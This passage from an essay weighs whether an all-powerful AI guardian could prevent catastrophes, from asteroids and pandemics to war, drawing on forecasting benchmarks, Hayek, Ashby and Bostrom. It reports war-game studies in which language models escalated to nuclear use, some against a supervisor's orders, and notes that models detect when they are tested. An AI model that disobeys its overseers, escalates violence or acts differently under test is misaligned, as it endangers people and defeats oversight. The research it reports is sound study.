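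People have tested one way of moving an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 NASA's 580 kg DART spacecraft, travelling at 6.1 km per second, struck Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Dimorphos had taken about 11.92 hours to complete an orbit, and *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (2023) found that the impact shortened this by 33 minutes, give or take one. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) cites a refined figure of 33.24 minutes, with an uncertainty of under two seconds. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened the orbit by only about seven minutes. The rest of the change came from the recoil as the collision threw out rock.

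The deflection was larger than models had predicted. The European Space Agency's Hera probe reached the asteroids in November 2026 after a two-year journey. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos, hundreds of loose boulders, and an asteroid that now tumbles chaotically. How far a given impact moves an asteroid depends partly on how loosely its rock holds together. A more capable model would help with this, but a probe may still have to examine the asteroid.

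Time is the other physical limit. A push along an asteroid's path changes how long it takes to orbit the Sun, so the displacement grows with every orbit. Changing its speed by one centimetre per second moves it by roughly 9,500 km over ten years, more than the Earth's radius, but by only about 950 km in one year. With one year's notice, the push has to be ten times as strong to produce the same displacement, and the spacecraft might spend most of that year getting there. DART's effect on the pair's path round the Sun was much smaller, because the push had to move the far heavier Didymos too. NASA reports that it changed their 770-day orbit by 0.15 seconds, which amounts to less than 20 km after ten years.

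### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro feared that the technology for moving asteroids would be more dangerous than the asteroids. They put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the coming century at one in a few thousand. But anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. Sagan and Ostro thought this would be harder, though not by orders of magnitude.

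A more complete asteroid catalogue would increase the risk of someone misusing deflection technology. Of the hundred or so large near-Earth asteroids known in 1994, only about one per century would pass close enough for an attacker to use. If astronomers found nearly all of the estimated 2,000, an attacker might need only a few years to identify a suitable one and send it into the Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought nobody could rule out such an attacker, citing Hitler's 1945 order to destroy what Germans themselves needed to survive. They recommended searching for asteroids at once but delaying the development of deflection technology until someone found a real threat, because there would probably be decades of warning.

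The philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge argues in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that being able to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth does not make someone able to hit the Earth with one, because a defender can send it anywhere else while an attacker has to aim it precisely. It also argues that an asteroid would be a poor weapon because it takes months or years to arrive, everyone can see it coming, it works only once, and the victims can deflect it. Anyone with the resources to aim one could build cheaper weapons of mass destruction. Founders Pledge concedes that the danger may grow if people settle other planets, because a colony on Mars could bombard the Earth without wrecking its own climate.

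These replies are persuasive about today's governments but less so about an AI guardian. Pushing the asteroid away again requires a defender with its own telescopes and spacecraft, and under total control the guardian would own or command all of them. The point about cheaper weapons still holds, but it offers little reassurance, because a hostile guardian would have those easier ways to kill people. Defenders would keep their advantage if several countries could track and deflect asteroids, but Sagan and Ostro considered such an arrangement "wildly unrealistic" in the politics of 1994.

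An honest attempt to deflect an asteroid can harm people who were safe before, because a mission that only partly succeeds may move the impact from one region to another. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls this the "Real Deflection Dilemma". *Threat Mitigation*, a 2006 paper on a spacecraft that would tow an asteroid slowly by gravity, points out that governments will often have to decide while the uncertainty in the asteroid's position is still wider than the Earth. Nobody had yet developed criteria for that decision. An AI could calculate the odds of an impact for each country along the asteroid's possible track, but this would not settle whether a government may reduce the danger to its own citizens by increasing the danger to someone else's.

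### Supervolcanoes

Rising magma sets off small earthquakes, swells the ground and releases gas, so volcanologists can often warn of an eruption days or weeks ahead. At Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, about ten weeks passed between the first steam explosions and the main eruption, and the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people. A supereruption would probably give signs too, perhaps for much longer, but no supereruption has been recorded with instruments, so forecasters don't know which signs would distinguish the build-up to one from the far more common unrest that ends without an eruption.

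Machine learning is good at picking faint earthquakes out of noisy records. In 2025 seismologists used it on 15 years of data from Yellowstone, the giant volcanic system in the western United States, and found about ten times as many earthquakes as earlier methods had. The added detections show much more clearly how fluids move underground, but the data include no eruption, which is the event forecasters most want to predict.

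Existing technology also could not drain or cool a body of magma that size in time to stop the eruption. People can leave the surrounding region, but the worldwide harm comes from fine particles high in the atmosphere that dim the Sun and ruin harvests. A warning would therefore be useful mainly for building up food stocks. An AI could plan the stocks very well, but governments would have to pay for them, possibly for decades, based on a forecast that might be wrong.

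### Natural pandemics

Humanity's long record of survival is least reliable as a guide to the risk from disease, because an infection that might once have died out in a single valley can now reach every continent within days. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that modern conditions would need to have multiplied the past risk by at least 14 for natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, or by at least 870 on their lowest bound for the past risk.

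Hospitals, laboratories and sewage sampling can reveal a new outbreak within days or weeks of its reaching a well-monitored place. AI can then improve forecasts somewhat. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities adapted a language model to predict Covid-19 hospital admissions in American states one to three weeks ahead. AI can also speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but design did not hold up the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and trials and manufacturing took up most of the time before American regulators authorised it in December. Finding out whether a vaccine still protects people after six months takes six months, unless someone can simulate the human immune system far better than is possible now.

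The other limits are organisational. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) call Covid-19 a "black elephant", a catastrophe that experts widely predicted and governments ignored. Specialists had called coronaviruses a time bomb after the SARS outbreak, yet New Zealand's pandemic plan dealt only with influenza. The country's decision-makers had not considered closing the border and running managed quarantine, which turned out to be their most effective measures. Boyd and Wilson blame short election cycles, departments that look only at their own area, and the lack of anyone accountable for risks that span several departments. The same departments might have ignored a more accurate warning too.

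### Solar storms

Natural hazards can also become worse as people come to depend on vulnerable technology. Solar storms did little harm to people without electricity, but a severe one can drive damaging currents through power lines. In March 1989 a storm blacked out Quebec within about 90 seconds and left some six million people without power for hours. A much larger storm could damage many transformers at once, and replacing a large transformer may take a year or more. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound is not useful for estimating this risk, because power grids are only about a century old.

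The main solar threat to power grids is a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of magnetised gas that usually takes one to three days to reach the Earth. The cloud that caused the 1859 storm took about 17 hours. Before a cloud arrives, grid operators can postpone maintenance, reduce loads and prepare to disconnect vulnerable equipment. In August 2025 IBM and NASA released Surya, an AI model trained on nine years of images of the Sun. It forecasts flares, the bursts of radiation that often accompany these clouds, up to two hours ahead.

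How much a cloud disturbs the grid depends heavily on the direction of its magnetic field. Forecasters can measure that reliably only when the cloud passes spacecraft about 1.5 million km from the Earth, 15 minutes to an hour before it arrives. Better software can improve guesses based on images, but a reliable measurement any earlier would require an instrument nearer the Sun. Grid operators also have to decide whether to cut people's power on the basis of a guess, and they will be blamed if the storm turns out to be mild.

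### Would an AI civilisation survive?

Most of these limits concern preventing disasters or warning people about them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) focuses more on surviving them. It considers institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Such an institution could keep copies of its information, and whatever it needed to rebuild, at many sites, so that no local disaster could destroy it.

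Asteroids and supervolcanoes cause global catastrophes mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for years, which kills plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines don't need food, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. Biological diseases would not infect them. An impact large enough to melt the Earth's surface would destroy them, but that would take an asteroid much larger than the one that killed the dinosaurs, and such impacts are far rarer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an AI civilisation could last at least millions of years.

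The argument is fairly strong for dust and disease. It is weaker for solar storms, because an AI civilisation would depend on electronics and power lines even more than people do. It could, however, shield its equipment and store spare transformers. The argument also depends on machines being able to run mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves, which they can't do in 2026. A disaster that starved the engineers now would soon stop the AI as well.

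Once machines could do all this, the institution "would not need to rely on humans for anything". That independence makes it robust, but it also removes the practical reason for keeping people alive. A few years without sunlight would disrupt the machines' energy supply and cause a famine among humans. People would survive only if the institution chose to feed and shelter them, and had prepared to do so on a large enough scale.

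### What protection would buy

Ord estimates the existential risk this century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural hazards and 1 in 6 from all hazards combined. If those figures are right, perfect protection from natural hazards would reduce the total from 16.67% to about 16.66%. An authority with total control, built only to provide that protection, would increase the total risk if it had more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, and nobody could currently show that its chance was lower than that.

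The benefits are larger for disasters that fall short of extinction. Sagan and Ostro estimated that a global impact catastrophe might kill 1.5 billion people about once every 500,000 years, an average of 3,000 deaths a year. That is far fewer than the 3 million a year they gave for smoking, but it was enough to justify a search costing $300 million. Pandemics kill far more people on average than asteroids do, and even a modest improvement in the response could save many lives. None of this requires final authority over everything or surveillance of people's private lives. Software that flags asteroids or warns grid operators can give advice, or act automatically in one domain.

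Natural hazards matter more over very long periods, because even Ord's estimate of a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per century adds up to a large risk over a million years. Anyone who hopes for a future that long will eventually want better protection from nature. But there is little reason to hurry, since taking an extra century to get that protection right would add about a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe.

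## Social catastrophes: whether a system can foresee and prevent what people do

Ord estimates that nearly all of this century's existential risk comes from what people do, so a guardian would have to focus mostly on people. Wars, terrorist attacks and the collapse of states depend on what people expect, so a published forecast can change them, whereas it cannot change an asteroid's path. Some of the people involved will also try to mislead the forecaster.

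### Why people are harder to predict than asteroids

Suppose a famine has a 60% chance if nobody acts. The government releases its grain reserves whenever the official forecast reaches 50%, and this cuts the chance to 10%. Any published forecast will then be wrong, because a forecast of 50% or more lowers the chance to 10%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 60%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that an accurate public forecast exists if people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. But governments often act at thresholds, as in this example. An AI could avoid the problem by keeping its forecast secret and acting on it alone, but then outsiders couldn't check it.

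A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two rival states have a 5% chance of war this year if both stay calm and a 70% chance if either mobilises, and each will mobilise if a trusted forecast goes above 20%. Forecasts of 5% and 70% would then both be accurate. The forecaster's choice between them would largely decide whether there is a war, and a record of accuracy would not show whether the forecaster had chosen the safer one.

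Terrorists hide their intentions, and so do generals planning a surprise attack. Suppose a guard can protect only one of two railway stations each day. If software always sends the guard to the station that looks riskier, an attacker who learns the rule will go to the other one. The guard does best by choosing at random, and the attacker still gets through half the time. A better forecast helps only if it draws on something the attacker failed to hide, such as an intercepted message. The need for such evidence pushes an AI guardian towards watching everyone, which brings false alarms.

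The worst social catastrophes have few or no precedents. Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, in August 1945, against an enemy that had none. Nuclear powers have never fought a full-scale war with each other, so there is no data on how such a war would start.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, he reasoned, and nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover, because working out a discovery in advance would mean already making it. Popper applied this to calculating machines as well as to people, though he still allowed for predictions about what would follow under stated conditions.

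His argument is strong when applied to the content of discoveries but weaker when applied to their general kind and timing. In 1939, physicists who knew about nuclear fission could foresee a bomb years before anyone built one. An AI that did research faster than people might also discover a new weapon before they did. But it could not foresee its own next discoveries, or those of an equally capable rival.

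Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In his example, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, before the year ended. One such miss would prove little, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but a run of misses in the same direction suggests a bias.

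### Predicting lives and wars

Prediction can be hard even when nobody is hiding anything or reacting to the forecast. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams received data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. The data covered almost 13,000 variables, recorded between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They saw the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions for other families.

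The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average for every family, and 1 is perfect. The best entries were barely better than a simple regression using four variables. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and averages over many families are much easier to predict than one family's future. But a guardian would sometimes need to predict what an individual will do, because one person could release an engineered virus.

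Wars involve more people and leave better records. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models in an earlier contest did worse than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss new conflicts in previously peaceful places.

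In the next contest, 13 teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They had to give probabilities for a range of death counts, because a small chance of a thousand deaths matters even if the most likely number is zero. The organisers compared the forecasts with a simple rule called "conflictology", which uses the death counts of the past 12 months as the range of possibilities for each coming month. In February 2025 PRIO, the Oslo institute, reported that this rule was ahead of every team, for whole countries and for smaller areas.

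By the end of the contest, the models in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) ranked first for small areas, squares about 55 km across. In tests on earlier years, they usually beat the simple rules, but not by much. On 2018 data, the main model scored 10% better than a forecast of no deaths anywhere, but on 2022 data, where a few extreme death tolls dominated the scores, it scored less than 1% better. The models were better at predicting where people would die than when. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the model's simulated outcomes had no deaths, but serious violence broke out.

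VIEWS still helps aid agencies decide where to send supplies. PRIO reports that it correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. But much of this accuracy comes from the tendency of wars to continue. Forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes a neural network whose average precision, a measure of how well it ranks violent places above peaceful ones, fell from about 0.6 to below 0.25 by the end of the forecast period.

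### AI against expert forecasters

Older language models were poor at predicting conflict. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested whether two of them could predict conflict escalation in 660 cases from 22 countries. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in every case from countries that the English-language media rarely cover. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in every case from the most heavily covered countries, missing all five escalations there. A simple regression with eleven variables, none of which identified the country, was more accurate than both models. The models' predictions seem to have depended more on the country's reputation than on recent events.

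Newer systems, which search for news and combine several models, do far better on general questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems ("bots"). It combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 shared questions. That summer, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, they scored −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

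ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar results. It uses Brier scores, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best AI 0.017 points behind superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were already statistically level with superforecasters.

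Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also says that many of the questions are easy, and that AI systems may be copying the prediction-market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price they were given.

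The Institute accepts that its human baseline is old, so that objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, where both teams answered the same questions over the same months. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead almost disappeared in the 2026 tournaments. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus competition in August. A year earlier he had thought the best models could not compete with the best people. For ordinary questions that resolve within a few months, AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters, and much cheaper and faster.

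### What a guardian would have to forecast

A typical Metaculus question in spring 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A guardian would have to estimate the probability of events like a nuclear war next month. Suppose one forecaster says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 10,000. If no war happens, their Brier scores for that month differ by about one millionth. At those monthly rates, a war should come about once in 83 years or once in 830. No tournament could show which forecaster was closer in time to be useful, and accurate forecasts of car deliveries wouldn't show that either number is right.

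Preventing a war also requires knowing what would happen if someone acted differently. Alexander calls this one of the main open problems in AI forecasting. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

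Even a perfect conditional forecast might not be enough. Peacekeepers usually go to dangerous places, so violence may be more likely where they are present even if they reduce it. A guardian that concluded peacekeepers cause violence would withdraw them. It needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen in the same situation with and without peacekeepers. Nobody can observe both in the real world, so the Institute is testing AI on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. This should show whether AI can reason about causes at all, though the game's rules are much simpler than politics.

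An effective warning also makes it harder to judge a system's accuracy from its record. If a forecast of war leads diplomats to prevent the war, the forecast looks like a false alarm. Training the system to avoid false alarms could then teach it to stop giving the warnings that work.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

An AI with authority over defence would also have to make decisions under threat. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries and let them choose among diplomatic and military actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour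 in 12 later models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Some of these models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the player whose action it had changed could see this.

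In 95% of the games both sides made nuclear threats or preparations. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing badly.

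Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game without a deadline, but in games with one it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other differences between those scenarios may explain part of the change.

These games also show that a good record of prediction can mislead. In two of them, Gemini had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one, GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini expected this to continue. It predicted a conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. In the other, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted only a threat.

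Simulations can show that a behaviour is possible, and Payne's results are enough to refute the idea that language models always back down when the stakes are high. But the simulations can't show how often a model would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The models' only information about the crisis came from the prompt, nobody could die, and the models may have been imitating a leader in a thriller. Payne's scenarios also gave one side a risk-tolerant leader and often made backing down costly. A model trained for command, or limited to giving advice, might behave very differently.

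Even if a model behaved cautiously in a thousand simulated crises, that would not show it was safe to put in charge of missiles, especially now that leading models often detect signs that they are being tested. Human leaders are also hard to test, but unlike any AI, they have a record of managing real nuclear crises since 1945 without a nuclear war. That record is short and may owe something to luck.

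### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

Better forecasts would not be enough to run a society from the centre. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that most of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and soon out of date. A shipping agent knows which vessel has room for more cargo this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break. No planner can collect all of this knowledge in time, but prices let people use it without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less, though few know why.

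One reply to Hayek is that computers can now collect the information. The economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. AI makes the reply much stronger, because it can read millions of reports, transcribe conversations and count lorries in satellite images. AI might well overcome Hayek's objection if it were only about the volume of data.

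People don't always report what they know. A farmer who expects the government to seize surplus grain has a reason to hide some of it. Satellites can measure his fields and sensors can monitor his barns, but neither can measure how much he would sell at a price nobody has offered him. He may not know himself until he gets the offer. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure" because it produces knowledge that did not exist before. Collecting more data doesn't help with facts of this kind, though experiments and markets do.

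The forecasting results partly support Hayek. On questions from busy prediction markets, the *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system, was less accurate than the market price, which combines the bets of many people. Combining the system's forecasts with the price was more accurate than using either alone, so the forecasts contained some information that the price lacked. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI matched the market's forecasts of American interest rates while relying heavily on market prices. A planner that abolished markets would lose this source of information.

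How much this matters depends on what the guardian has to do. Stopping a country from enriching uranium doesn't require information about what millions of people want, but preventing famine or economic collapse requires much of the knowledge Hayek described, or at least leaving working markets in place.

### Matching the variety of threats

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated a different limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), based on how many different responses a controller can make. In its simplest form, his law of requisite variety applies when different disturbances lead to different results if the controller responds to them in the same way. The controller then can't reduce the number of possible results below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

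Suppose a river can rise by any whole number of metres from 1 to 6, and a floodgate can lower the water by 0 or 1 metre. The operator wants the final level to be the same every time. If the gate lowers the water only for floods of 2, 4 and 6 metres, the final levels are 1, 3 and 5 metres. Even with a perfect forecast, the operator can't reduce the six possible floods to fewer than three levels, because the gate has only two settings. A gate with six settings, from 0 to 5 metres, could bring every flood to 1 metre.

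AI can greatly increase the number of different responses available to a controller. It could write different instructions for every town or design a different drug for each new virus. But somebody still has to make and deliver the drug, so factories and ships may limit how many different responses the controller can carry out long before computing power does. Opponents with their own AI can also invent more kinds of attack.

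The law is weaker than it may seem, because one response sometimes works against many threats. A wall seven metres high keeps out all six floods, and the operator doesn't need to know which one is coming. Ventilation that removes airborne germs can likewise work against viruses nobody has identified. In such cases Ashby's assumption fails, and the controller needs far fewer responses than there are threats.

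A guardian can also reduce the number of disturbances by restricting what people do. Closing every biology laboratory would prevent many kinds of accident with a single order, but it would also stop the research that produces vaccines. If a guardian cannot keep up with the variety of people's behaviour, making people more alike may be easier. This is a danger even with a well-meaning guardian, because the restrictions would make its task easier and its results look better.

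### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile tried to apply these ideas. In 1971 one of its officials, Fernando Flores, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer, who drew on Ashby's work, to help coordinate the country's newly nationalised industries. The resulting system, Project Cybersyn, used telex machines to send production figures from factories to Santiago, where a program on a mainframe computer looked for unusual changes. Beer's team also worked on an economic simulator and built a futuristic operations room with seven chairs.

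If a factory's figures looked wrong, Cybersyn gave its managers some time to fix the problem before alerting anyone above them. The system was not meant to exert total control. Beer's answer to Ashby's law was to let local people deal with most of the variety and send only what they could not handle to the centre.

The telex network was the most useful part. In October 1972 a strike by truck owners threatened supplies of food and fuel. Officials used the network to find out where goods were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks they still had, which helped the government survive the strike. The more ambitious parts made less progress. In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the historian Eden Medina describes late data, a shortage of equipment and an operations room that never got beyond a prototype.

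Modern AI could fix many of these faults. It could read every factory's figures within seconds and run far better simulations than Beer's team could. But the truck owners were on strike because they opposed the government's policies, and better information about the roads did not change their minds. Information did not stop the army either. In June 1973 a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace, so Allende's government had a clear warning that officers might try to overthrow it. The armed forces did so on 11 September, and the new regime soon ended the project.

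## The argument that some technologies can be made safe only by near-total control

An authority that cannot predict who will carry out an attack could watch everybody and step in when someone starts to prepare one. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that civilisation might need such a system.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

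Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a history in which bombs were easy to make. In it, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a battery's current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the expelled students guess at the reason, and physicists abroad find the answer anyway. After a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people for possessing them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear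 weapons until nobody can build any more.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology continues to develop, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which describes today's world, has three features:

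- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

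Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. Civilisation might still recover from such a catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever threatened human extinction. Bostrom set the threshold there because even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

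### Which dangers call for which kind of control

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance of individuals is central to only one of them.

| Type and example | What goes wrong | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Essential | Needed if any state will not police its own territory |
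| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do devastating harm | Little help, possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Many people gain from small harms that add up to devastation | Usually unnecessary | Needed to make every state do its part |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology that seemed safe turns out to be deadly | No direct help | No direct help |

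A Type 1 technology could destroy the world through many separate attacks or through a single one. If anyone could easily build a bomb that destroys a city, hundreds of people acting separately might do enough damage. If the bomb instead took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough.

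The example of a safe first strike comes from the Cold War. Nuclear strategists widely believe that by the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because the other seemed unable to destroy all of its missile submarines at once. Bostrom notes that the submarines may have been more vulnerable than strategists thought, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet ones were. If both sides could easily have tracked submarines, and neither could have detected a missile launch in time to respond, each would have had reason to strike first. Watching ordinary citizens would not remove that incentive, and might even make war more likely, because states with strong control over their populations have fought the bloodiest wars.

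In the climate example, governments can let a few polluters escape and punish others afterwards, so they don't need to catch anyone in advance. The difficulty is getting every country to join in. In Type 0, even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead because they had misjudged the risk. More caution could help, but neither a world government nor a police force is necessarily more cautious.

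Some dangers require both policing and governance. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single country without effective surveillance would put everyone at risk. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. His typology leaves out breakdowns that can happen without a dangerous invention, which are the subject of the separate "fragile world hypothesis".

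### The argument in five premises

The case for watching everyone can be set out like this:

1. If technology continues to develop, somebody will discover an easy way to cause devastation.
2. Defences against it will not arrive in time.
3. Enough people will want to use it.
4. Secrecy, control of materials and other targeted measures will not stop them all.
5. Once the danger is visible, it will be too late to start building a system that can.

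If all five premises are true, governments have a reason to build universal surveillance, and the power to intervene everywhere, before anyone knows which technology will require it. The premises support a power to see and stop any attempt at mass destruction, but they don't justify making the authority that holds it unstoppable, which is the other half of total control.

### Is there such a technology?

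People have been inventing things for thousands of years without drawing a black ball, and countless combinations of matter have occurred in nature without setting the planet alight. This record favours what the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the idea that black-ball technologies are extremely unlikely to arise even in a semi-anarchic world.

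Nielsen replies that nature searches at random, and billions of years are enough to try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, whereas people who understand the science can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts most fires out. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a chemist with a little oxygen and a strong spark might start a fire that consumed everything. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a danger could stay hidden until somebody learnt enough chemistry. Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would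 never go off.

No experiment can safely settle whether the hypothesis is true. It covers every technology anyone could ever invent, and the most direct way to prove that a "recipe for ruin" (Nielsen's term) exists would be to find one. So the first premise is a serious possibility, but nobody can give it a reliable probability. That weakens the whole argument, since Bostrom says the case for more control is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

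### Could defences catch up?

How dangerous a technology is depends on what else exists. Nielsen notes that fire is much easier to deal with where there are fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and suitable laws. Cheap vaccines, masks and air filters might likewise make engineered viruses easier to deal with. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. He recommends "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that each defence arrives before the danger or soon after it.

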